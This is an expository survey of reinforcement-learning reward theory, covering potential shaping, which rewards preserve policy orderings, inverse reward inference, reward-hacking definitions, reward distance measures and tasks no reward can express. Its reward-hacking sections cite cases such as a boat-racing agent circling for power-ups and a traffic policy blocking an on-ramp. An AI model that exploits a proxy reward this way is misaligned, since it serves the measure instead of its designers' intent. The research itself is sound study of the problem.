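The shaped rewards are the negatives of the losses in the performance difference identity. An agent that always picks the action with the largest immediate reward now follows the optimal policy, ab, instead of choosing b twice.

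Finding V* is usually the hard part. In *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026) study algorithms that gradually adjust the rewards, without altering the underlying problem, until the action with the largest immediate reward is also the best one in the long run. According to Baroncini and colleagues, an earlier algorithm of this type needs about as many samples as the best versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values, and is easier to run in parallel.

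Shaping can change how fast a program learns even though it does not change the order. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the original rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates of the action values. A good potential therefore helps in the same way as good initial estimates.

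Shaping does not preserve comparisons between states. The value of ab is 1.8 from state 1 and 1 from state 2, but after shaping by V* it is 0 from both. Someone choosing where the system starts could not use the shaped values to tell which state is better.

### When the potentials do not cancel

Suppose the designer gives state 1 a potential of 1 and state 2 a potential of 0 at every step, but forgets to set the final potential to zero. The rewards become 0.8 for a, 0.5 for b and 1 for state 2, and the best policy from state 1 changes from ab to aa:

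| Policy | Original return | Return with the final potential | Chance of ending in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1/2 |
| aa | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| bb | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3/4 |
| ba | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |

The final potential acts as an extra reward of 1 for ending in state 1. Policy aa always ends there, while ab does so only half the time.

Over an infinite horizon with discounting, the final potential doesn't affect the order of policies if the potential is bounded, because, as Jenner and colleagues explain, the discount factor shrinks it toward zero as the run gets longer. With a finite horizon, the final potential must be zero, or at least have the same expected value under every policy. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, credit Grzes (2017) with extending shaping to this setting. If runs can end early, the potential should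 also be zero in every state where they end. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) include this condition in their definition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

The potentials also fail to cancel if the designer uses the wrong discount factor. Suppose state 1 has a potential of 10 at step 2 and all other potentials are zero. The designer adds 0.9Φ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s), but the agent does not discount. The agent gains 9 on entering state 1 at step 2 and loses 10 on leaving, so each such visit lowers its return by 1. Policy ab always visits state 1 at step 2, and its return from state 1 falls to 0.8. Policy bb does so half the time, and its return falls to 1, so bb now ranks above ab.

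A third problem arises when designers revise the potentials during training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt the reward as the agent learns, and examines when the classical guarantees still hold. If a state's potential rises from 2 to 5 while the agent is in it, the agent gains 2 on entering and loses 5 on leaving, a net loss of 3. A potential that depends on the step avoids this, because the agent gains Φ_{t+1}(s') on entering s' and loses the same amount on leaving.

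### Moving reward between next states

When a reward depends on the next state, a designer can raise it for one next state and lower it for another without changing its mean. For example, action b gives a reward of 1 whichever state comes next. It could instead give 2 if the system stays in state 1 and 0 if it moves to state 2. The backward recursion uses only the mean reward, so no value changes. Rewards for transitions that never happen can be anything.

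This works only while the transition probabilities stay the same. An agent that cared about risk would value b differently, because b's reward is now uncertain.

### Why no other change preserves the whole order

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a converse for discounted infinite-horizon processes. If every state is reachable, two reward functions produce the same start-state order only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and moving reward between next states turns one into the other. Potential shaping includes adding a constant.

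The theorem covers randomized policies as well as deterministic ones, so x = 0.8 and x = 0.9 are not order-equivalent even though they rank the four deterministic policies identically. For example, consider the policy that chooses a or b with equal probability at step 1 and takes b at step 2. From state 1, its value is higher than that of aa at x = 0.8 (1.65 against 1.6) but lower at x = 0.9 (1.7 against 1.8).

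A similar result holds for a finite horizon when rewards may differ from step to step. To prove this for a fixed start distribution, let J(π) and J'(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions r and r' that rank all policies alike.

The first part shows that J' = cJ + d for some positive c and some constant d. For any two policies and any weighted average of their visit counts, some randomized policy has that average as its visit counts. Returns are linear in visit counts, so this policy's return is the same weighted average of the two policies' returns, under both reward functions.

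Take two policies π_0 and π_1 with J(π_0) < J(π_1), and choose c and d so that the equation holds for both. Now consider any third policy π:

- If J(π) lies between J(π_0) and J(π_1), some mixture of π_0 and π_1 ties with π under r. It must then also tie with π under r'. The equation holds for the mixture, so it holds for π.
- If J(π) is above J(π_1), some mixture of π_0 and π ties with π_1 under both reward functions. Since the equation holds for π_0 and π_1, it must hold for π too. The argument for a return below J(π_0) is the same.

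Economists use this argument to show that a person's choices between gambles determine a utility function up to scale and an added constant.

The second part concerns the remainder u = r' − cr. Every policy has the same return, d, under u. Suppose that in some reachable state at the last step, two actions had different rewards under u. A policy that reached this state could then change its return by switching between them, which is impossible. So all actions there have the same reward, W_H(s). One step earlier, the same reasoning shows that the reward under u plus the expected value of W_H in the next state must be equal for all actions. Call this sum W_{H−1}(s), and continue back to step 1. With W_{H+1} = 0, the result is

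u_t(s, a) = W_t(s) − Σ_{s'} P_t(s' | s, a) W_{t+1}(s')

This is potential shaping with the potential −W. Hence r' is a positive multiple of r plus shaping, wherever the system can go. Rewards in unreachable states are free, because no start-state comparison involves them. (If all policies tie under r, they also tie under r', and the second part applies to both directly.)

The result lets us count how many reward numbers matter. A process with 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, in which every state is reachable at every step, has 150 reward numbers. Shaping accounts for 50 of them, one for each state and step, and scaling accounts for one more, so 99 remain.

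In the two-state example, the reward consists of six numbers, three for each of the two steps. Shaping accounts for four of these six degrees of freedom and scaling for one. Apart from signs, the order therefore depends only on the ratio of the loss from taking b at step 1 to the loss from taking a at step 2. This ratio is 0.3 to 0.2 at x = 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.1 at x = 0.9.

### What dominance leaves open

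Dominance can contain less information about the rewards than a start-state order does. In a one-step problem, dominance compares rewards separately in each state, so multiplying the rewards in each state by a different positive number doesn't change it.

Suppose a good action earns 3 in one state and 1 in another, while a bad action earns 0 in both. One policy acts well only in the first state and another only in the second. If the two states are equally likely to be the start state, the first policy averages 1.5 and the second 0.5. Multiplying the second state's rewards by 10 raises the second policy's average to 5, which reverses the start-state order. The two policies remain incomparable under dominance, because each still does better in one of the states.

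In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) found this problem in the training of language models, where each prompt is a state and each response is an action. People usually compare two responses to the same prompt, and these comparisons don't show how much one prompt matters relative to another. In one example, model A is better by 100 on one prompt, where it avoids a dangerous medical error, while model B is better by 0.2 on each of two others. Model B wins more comparisons, but model A is far more valuable overall. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm that learns only from such comparisons can always select the most preferred model.

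With more than one step, transitions can link the scales of different states. Suppose the agent in the two-state example takes b with probability q at step 1 and always takes b at step 2. At x = 0.8, this policy dominates aa exactly when q is at most 2/3, which is the ratio of 0.2 to 0.3. At x = 0.9, the limit is 1/4. Dominance between randomized policies therefore determines the same ratio as the start-state order does. But if a process consists of separate parts that the system never moves between, each part can still have its own scale.

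### Changes that preserve only the best policies

Many more changes are possible if only the optimal policies have to stay the same. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them for discounted processes, and the finite-horizon version is similar. Choose any numbers W_t(s), with W_{H+1} = 0, to serve as the new optimal values. Then choose any rewards that satisfy

r'_t(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P_t(s' | s, a) W_{t+1}(s') ≤ W_t(s)

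with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The inequality keeps every inferior action inferior, but by any amount. Lowering x from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, leaves ab optimal but changes the losses from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.4.

Whether the order of the non-optimal policies matters depends on how well the agent optimizes. Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order. Otherwise, an agent that misses the best policy under the new rewards could settle on one that was much worse under the old rewards.

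To use this extra freedom, a designer must already know something about which actions are best. An addition that is safe for any original rewards must be safe when those rewards are all zero. Every policy ties in that case and must still tie after the addition, so by the argument above the addition's mean for each state and action must be shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that if the transition probabilities are also unknown, the addition must be shaping for each individual transition. Jenner and colleagues showed that this remains true with some partial knowledge, such as knowing that the environment is a grid but not where its walls are.

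Forbes and colleagues use the extra freedom by estimating, during training, which actions are best. They worked on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with rewards so rare that an agent usually needs a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. This bonus can distract the agent from the game. Some earlier methods, based on potentials, gave the agent bonuses during an episode and subtracted them all at the end. In this game, none of the earlier methods that Forbes and colleagues tested did better than the unmodified bonus.

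Their own method corrects the bonus only when the bonus would change which actions are best, and it outperformed the unmodified bonus. The theoretical guarantee uses the true optimal values, but the program has to use neural networks' estimates of them.

### Inferring rewards from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its actions, but optimal behavior reveals little about those rewards. In the two-state example, an observer who sees an optimal agent follow ab learns only that x is at least 1/2. Skalse and Abate explain that optimal behavior cannot determine the whole order because a finite process has only finitely many combinations of optimal actions, while there are infinitely many orders.

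Imperfect behavior can be more informative, because the frequency of a mistake may indicate its cost. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximizes its discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of their randomness. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. If the observer knows λ, the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities P, the rewards that explain a policy π are exactly those of the form

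r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) v(s')

where v can be any function of the state. The last two terms are potential shaping, so behavior of this kind determines the order of all policies even though it does not determine the rewards. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards, but the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The 10 values of v remain free.

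A finite horizon can remove this freedom if the rewards are the same at every step. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for this, and the two-state example shows how it can happen. With λ = 1 and x = 0.8, the agent in state 1 takes b about 35 percent of the time at step 1 and 55 percent at step 2, the last step. At step 2, the log odds of b over a equal the difference in their rewards, 0.2. At step 1, the log odds are −0.6. The 0.8 difference must come from the 50 percent risk of landing in state 2, so with one step left, the value of state 1 is 1.6 higher than that of state 2. About 0.8 of this comes from having a choice in state 1, including the entropy bonus. The remaining 0.8 is the difference between the rewards for a and state 2, so the observer has recovered every reward up to an added constant.

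This would not work if the rewards could change between steps, because a lower reward for b at step 1 could explain the same behavior. It would also fail if the actions did not affect the next state. In general, when rewards are constant over time, the last step limits the ambiguity to a number w(s) added to all rewards in state s. At the step before, the expected w of the next state must be the same for every available action. If actions lead to sufficiently different next states, only a constant w satisfies this.

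Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between whole runs can reveal more about the reward than perfectly consistent ones. Someone who always prefers the run with the higher return reveals only which return is higher. The size of the gap can also be inferred from a person's error rate if they make more mistakes when the returns are close, but this depends on the exact form of the noise.

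Whitfill and Slocum doubt that the usual form fits human judgments. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would each lead nearly everyone to choose the improved response, so choice frequencies would make the two improvements look equally important. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay for the better response, and collected more than 25,000 answers. A model trained on these answers predicted further ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The first model had an advantage because it trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict, but the result suggests that the stated amounts contain information that the choices lack.

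Inference also depends on correct assumptions about the agent. For the two standard models of noisy behavior, Skalse and Abate find that misjudging the amount of noise only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the order of policies unchanged. A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can change even which policies are optimal. They find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the factor somewhat arbitrarily. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they add that most methods assume exponential discounting, while behavioral research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, which no single discount factor can describe.

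Rewards that order policies correctly in one environment may order them wrongly in another. Suppose an observer infers that b gives a reward of 11 when the system stays in state 1 and −9 when it moves to state 2. The mean is 1, which matches the true reward, so the inferred rewards fit the original environment. If the probability of staying rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the inferred mean becomes 5, while the true reward is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, this kind of error can be any size wherever the transition probabilities differ.

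Cao and colleagues show that when rewards depend only on the state and action, observing the same agent under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the rewards up to a constant. The behavior in each setting is consistent with a different family of shaped rewards, and the true rewards must belong to both families.

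## When two reward functions disagree about policies

The reward function that a designer writes down, called the proxy, often differs from the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. Suppose that in the two-state example the true reward for action a is 0.8, but the designer sets it to 0.55. From state 1, the policies have these returns:

| Policy | True return (x = 0.8) | Proxy return (x = 0.55) |
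|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.8 | 1.55 |
| aa | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| bb | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ba | 1.4 | 1.275 |

Policy ab is best in both columns, so the error does no harm if the agent finds the best policy. But aa has a higher true return than bb and ba, and a lower proxy return than either. If training moves the agent from aa to bb and ends there, its proxy return rises by 0.4 and its true return falls by 0.1.

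With a larger error, the agent's true return can rise at first and then fall. Suppose the proxy reward for a is 0.4, which makes bb the best policy under the proxy. An agent that starts with aa and optimizes its last step first moves to ab and then to bb. Its proxy return rises from 0.8 to 1.4 to 1.5, while its true return rises from 1.6 to 1.8 and then falls to 1.5. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

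*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the pattern using the solid formed by all possible visit counts. The agent first moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. When it reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lower the true return. The paper proposes a rule for stopping early, which in this example would stop the agent at ab.

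### Hackable pairs

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π' with

J_1(π) < J_1(π') and J_2(π) > J_2(π')

The two rewards are unhackable if no pair of policies satisfies both inequalities. Both are strict, so a pair that ties under one reward does not count. Whether the rewards are unhackable depends on the environment and on the set of policies the agent might follow, but not on which reward is the proxy.

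A pair of rewards is unhackable if the two are order-equivalent or if one is trivial, meaning that all policies tie under it. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

The definition makes no assumption about how the agent searches for better policies. Skalse and colleagues chose it because learning programs are unpredictable and can improve suddenly by finding a new kind of behavior. In a boat-racing game, for example, one agent went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into those where the reward is flawed and those where the agent exploits a bug or gap in its training environment, and notes that the two overlap.

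### Randomized policies always reveal a disagreement

If the horizon is finite, the start distribution is fixed, and the agent can randomize, any two non-trivial rewards that are not order-equivalent are hackable. The proof again uses mixtures of policies, whose returns are weighted averages of the original policies' returns.

Since the rewards are not order-equivalent, they differ on some pair of policies. If they rank this pair in opposite orders, they are hackable. Otherwise the pair ties under one reward only. Label the rewards and policies so that

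J_1(π) = J_1(π') and J_2(π) > J_2(π')

Because the first reward is non-trivial, there is a policy ρ with J_1(ρ) ≠ J_1(π). A small share of ρ is enough to break the tie:

- If J_1(ρ) is higher than J_1(π), mix a little of ρ into π'. The mixture now beats π under the first reward. Under the second reward it still loses to π, provided the share of ρ is small enough.
- If J_1(ρ) is lower, mix a little of ρ into π. The mixture now loses to π' under the first reward but still beats it under the second.

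For example, let x be 2/3 in the proxy and 0.7 in the true reward. The two rewards rank the deterministic policies alike, except that aa and ba tie at 1.33 under the proxy but have true returns of 1.4 and 1.35. Mixing 10 percent of ab into ba gives a proxy return of 1.37, above aa's 1.33, but a true return of 1.385, below aa's 1.4.

Any error in x, however small, makes the proxy and the true reward hackable in this way.

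Skalse and colleagues give a similar short proof for policies that can use the whole history. The proof is harder for stationary policies in a process without a fixed end, because a mixture of two stationary policies is usually not stationary. For example, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" in a hallway means choosing a direction once and keeping to it, whereas a stationary policy that goes each way half the time chooses again at every step.

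The main theorem of "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" is that two non-trivial unhackable rewards must be order-equivalent on any set of stationary policies that contains an open set (roughly, a policy together with all slightly different versions of it). The visit counts of these policies can change slightly in every possible direction. Both returns are linear in the visit counts, so unless the two rewards rank policies identically, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, which makes the pair hackable.

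The theorem still applies if we exclude the bad policies that a competent learner would avoid, because the policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best contain an open set, however small that distance is. It also applies to policies that are nearly deterministic.

Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers a planner with the right rewards but a wrong model of the environment. On any set of policies that contains an open set, the wrong model reverses the order of some pair of policies unless it ranks them all correctly or gives them all the same value.

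### Finite sets of policies and the cleaning robot

If the agent can follow only finitely many policies, such as the deterministic ones, more pairs of reward functions are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function is then unhackable with some non-trivial reward function that is not order-equivalent to it.

We can find the partner by gradually changing the original reward into its negative, avoiding trivial rewards on the way. This must eventually reverse the order. At the first point where the order changes, some strict preferences have become ties, but none has been reversed. In the two-state example, lowering x from 0.8 to 0.75 makes aa tie with bb and leaves every other comparison unchanged.

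*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a second reward must rank them the same way (equivalent), rank them the opposite way (hackable) or make them tie (trivial).

Skalse and colleagues illustrate finite sets with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight deterministic policies. Each room has a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms the robot cleans.

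| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Pair in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

In the first row, the designer forgets the kitchen, so one set of rooms can have a higher proxy return than another only if it contains more of the two remaining rooms, the attic and the bedroom. The second set can make up for at most one missing room by including the kitchen, so its true return can equal the first set's but not exceed it.

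In the second row, the designer also forgets the bedroom. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. Leaving out details is safe here only if the omitted details together do not outweigh any detail that remains.

The last two rows show a designer who ignores differences between rooms. Ignoring them is safe when the kitchen is worth 2, because any two rooms are worth more than any one, but fails when the kitchen is worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5.

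Even the first row is safe only for a deterministic robot. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. Its true return is 1.5 and its proxy return is 0.5. Cleaning only the attic returns 1 under both rewards, so it has a higher proxy return but a lower true return. Many learning programs randomize to explore, so a guarantee that covers only deterministic policies is of limited use.

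Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward written for a narrow task will almost certainly be hackable with respect to people's broader values. They recommend training policies on learned rewards in a controlled setting and checking the policies before anyone relies on them.

### Is the definition too strict?

Two reward functions are hackable if they order even one pair of policies in opposite ways, even if the difference in return is tiny and the agent would never encounter those policies. Skalse and colleagues call this definition "arguably too strict". They are less worried about complex behavior with a low proxy return and a high true return, because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not first learn to solve climate change and then unlearn it. A designer also cannot tell from hackability alone how the trained agent will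 behave. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the resulting policy could be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

One remedy is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a reversal only if the two policies' returns differ by more than a tolerance ε under both rewards. For x = 0.8 and x = 0.55, the smaller of the two differences is at most about 0.19 in any reversal, even between randomized policies, so no reversal would count with ε = 0.2.

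For errors in the transition probabilities, the paper derives a planning horizon within which no larger reversal can occur. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. With discount factor γ, a sufficient condition is

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

If δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the right side is 10, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9.

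Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and propose a different definition. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

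Under this definition, the proxy with x = 0.55 is harmless when the true value is 0.8, because both rewards have the same best policy. The proxy with x = 0.4 can still fail. Suppose the base policy chooses a or b with equal probability each time the agent is in state 1. Along the base policy's path from state 1, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.84, and the policy's true return is 1.575. The policy that maximizes the proxy, bb, has a lower true return of 1.5.

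Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in several simulations. In one, autonomous cars shared a road with human drivers. The true reward penalized commuting time, and the proxy reward was average speed. A policy trained on the proxy blocked a highway on-ramp, which let traffic on the highway move freely while the cars on the ramp stood still. Its true reward was about −57,000, compared with −2,280 for the base policy.

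Adding a penalty for moving away from the base policy's visit counts then raised the score to −1,150. A proven lower bound on the change in true return allows a weaker penalty when the correlation is higher. The score of −1,150 comes from the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer who does not know the true reward may have trouble finding. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one.

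### Measuring the distance between rewards

A graded measure should be small when a proxy is nearly right and large when it is badly wrong. The numerical difference between rewards does not behave this way. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the numbers a lot but does not change the order of policies. Rewards of 0.01, 0.008 and 0 are very close to −0.01, −0.008 and 0, but they give the opposite order.

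Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, standardize the rewards before comparing them. (STARC is short for "standardised reward comparison".) The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove any differences due to potential shaping or to moving reward between next states.
2. Divide each result by its overall size, so that scale does not matter.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

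One way to do the first step is to replace every reward with the advantage of its action under a fixed reference policy. This also works with a finite horizon. In the two-state example, with ab as the reference and x = 0.8, the advantages are −0.3 for b at step 1, −0.2 for a at step 2, and zero otherwise. With x = 0.55, the first two are −0.05 and −0.45.

The size of each pair is the square root of its sum of squares, which is 0.36 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. Dividing each pair by its size gives (−0.83, −0.55) and (−0.11, −0.99). The straight-line distance between these is 0.84, and half of that is 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means that the orders are exactly opposite. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the same scale but a different first step, choosing the version of each reward with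 the smallest sum of squares.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards are order-equivalent. It also bounds how much true return an agent can lose by trusting the proxy. Suppose the agent moves from one policy to another whose proxy return is at least as high. The largest possible fall in true return, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns, lies between two positive constants times the distance. A large distance therefore guarantees that some such move causes a large loss. The constants depend on the environment and the choice of STARC distance.

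In the example, true returns from state 1 range from 1.4 to 1.8 when x = 0.8, a gap of 0.4. Three proxies give these results:

| x in the proxy | Distance | Largest fall in true return | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 31% |
| 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 83% |

For x = 0.55, the true return falls most, from 1.78 to 1.5, when the agent moves to bb from a policy that takes a at step 1 and then takes a again with probability 1/9. Both policies have a proxy return of 1.5. The loss for x = 0.9 comes entirely from randomized policies.

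An earlier distance, EPIC, bounds only the loss from adopting the proxy's optimal policy. The STARC bound covers any two policies, so it also applies to an agent that only partly optimizes the proxy. Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated decision processes with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, a variant of EPIC that uses the transition probabilities. The test measured losses only between optimal policies, so it did not check the STARC bound for other policies.

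Sample-based estimates of the distance can be inaccurate. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, with the shaped version closest to the original and the negative of the original farthest from it.

Standardization can also help in training. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent against the worst reward in a set of plausible ones. Many rewards in such a set differ only by shaping, so searching among them wastes effort. Keeping only one reward from each group that differs only by shaping leaves the best worst-case return unchanged, and in the paper's experiments it led to higher returns in fewer training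 steps.

### Comparing a reward with human rankings

To calculate a STARC distance, one needs the true reward, which a designer usually does not have. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such distances for data where the true rewards are known. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's ranking of example runs. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is

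(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank oppositely. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In one example, a car's return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe trip and a 10 percent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward function. Most people would prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

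The same formula can compare two reward functions. The reward functions with x = 0.8 and x = 0.55 order four of the six pairs of deterministic policies the same way and two in opposite ways, so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. For x = 0.8 and x = 0.9, the coefficient is 1, but only because the sample contains no randomized policies. A high coefficient is therefore reassuring only if the policies in the sample are varied enough to expose important mistakes. The coefficient also ignores the size of each disagreement.

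Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The task took place on a small grid with food and water, where an agent has to avoid hunger but cannot eat while it is thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose which of two reward functions matched it better. Each participant worked under three conditions:

| Information about each reward | Share of choices that trained better agents | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
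|---|---|---|
| Reward function only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| Reward function and coefficient | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| Reward function, coefficient and plot of the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

The differences from the first condition were statistically significant for both measures. Participants also finished faster on average with the coefficient, but those differences were not significant, and the times do not include the work of producing the ranking.

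The researchers generated the ranking in this study from the number of steps the agent spent without hunger, not from a human expert's judgment. They used the same score to judge the trained agents. The results show that the coefficient helps people use an accurate ranking. A human expert's ranking could contain mistakes, and the researchers did not test how well the method works when it does.

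## Which policy orders no reward function can produce

In the two-state example, rewards can produce only ten of the 24 possible rankings of the four policies without ties, and letting the rewards differ from step to step adds no others. The last action matters half as much after b as after a, because an agent that takes b at step 1 has only a 50 percent chance of being in state 1 at step 2:

J(bb) − J(ba) = ½ [ J(ab) − J(aa) ]

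Twelve of the 24 rankings are impossible because they would give these two gaps opposite signs. Two more are impossible because of the sizes of the gaps. The ranking bb, ab, aa, ba puts ab and aa between bb and ba, so the smaller gap (between bb and ba) would have to contain the larger one (between ab and aa). The reverse ranking fails for the same reason.

A designer can make any particular deterministic policy the best one by giving a reward of 1 for every action that policy takes and 0 for every other action. If the designer also cares how other policies compare, there may be no reward function that produces the desired order.

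### Different actions in two rooms

Suppose an agent visits room 1 at step 1 and room 2 at step 2, whatever it does. Each room has the same two buttons, c and d, and the agent should press a different button in each room. The acceptable policies are cd and dc, and the unacceptable ones are cc and dd. Abel and colleagues use a version of this task with no fixed end as their main example of a task that no reward function can express.

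The difficulty is that returns are sums:

J(cd) + J(dc) = J(cc) + J(dd)

Each side of the equation contains each of the four rewards once. If cd and dc both have the highest possible return, M, then the right side is 2M. Neither cc nor dd can return more than M, so both must return exactly M, and all four policies tie. Even if cd and dc have different returns, they cannot both beat cc and dd, because the right side would then be larger than the left.

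For other tasks, allowing acceptable policies to have different returns does help. Suppose only dd is unacceptable. The other three policies cannot tie for best unless dd ties with them, but a reward of 1 for c and 0 for d gives cc a return of 2, cd and dc a return of 1 each, and dd a return of 0.

A reward function can express the different-actions task if the state records the first button. Room 2 then becomes two states, "room 2 after c" and "room 2 after d". If the reward is 1 for pressing d in "room 2 after c" or c in "room 2 after d", and 0 otherwise, then cd and dc have return 1, while cc and dd have return 0.

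The extra state also allows new policies, such as pressing whichever button the agent has not pressed yet, which is best in every state. The policy cd is best only from the start, because it has the agent press d in room 2 even if the agent has already pressed d. An agent that follows cd from the start never faces that case, since it always reaches room 2 by pressing c.

### The impossibility theorem

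Abel and colleagues study three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial order of policies, and a partial order of runs of a fixed length. An order of runs could, for instance, rank reaching a goal within thirty steps above reaching a nearer subgoal within twenty. For each kind, they prove that some task in some environment cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the latest transition. The different-actions task is a counterexample for all three kinds, because each of its policies produces exactly one run.

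In their other counterexample, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies have the same start-state return under any reward function, although dominance can separate them. No reward function can express the different-actions task, even when policies are compared in every state.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem as if every finite process had a set of policies that no reward function can express. This claim is stronger than the original result, and it is false because, in a process with one state, two actions and one step, a designer can reward the acceptable action, or reward both equally if both are acceptable.

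The proofs contain a quick test for inexpressible sets. If a reward function makes every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one, then changing one action at a time can turn any acceptable policy into any other without leaving the set. This is because single changes that never lower the return can turn any policy into a given optimal policy, so if the starting policy is acceptable, every policy along the way is too.

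The set {cd, dc} fails the test because the only policies between its members are cc and dd. The four policies that always move in the same direction on a grid also fail, because any two of them differ in every cell. Passing the test does not guarantee that some reward function makes the policies in a set, and no others, optimal. The set {cc, cd, dc} passes, but any reward function that makes all three optimal also makes dd optimal.

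### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

The linear program that searches for a reward function needs one inequality for each comparison between policies. Comparing the acceptable policies with every other policy usually requires far too many inequalities. Abel and colleagues show that it is enough to compare them with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action. With 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, only 100 policies differ from a given policy by a single action, so the fringe of two acceptable policies has at most 200 members.

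The program only needs to compare acceptable policies with the fringe, because changing one action at a time can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one without lowering its return at any step. The optimal policy must be acceptable. Otherwise, improving an acceptable policy in this way would lead through the fringe, where returns are lower. The changes that turn an unacceptable policy into the optimal one therefore also lead through the fringe, so its return is no higher than that of the fringe policy they reach. The program maximizes the gap in return between the acceptable policies and the fringe. If the largest possible gap is zero, no reward function expresses the task.

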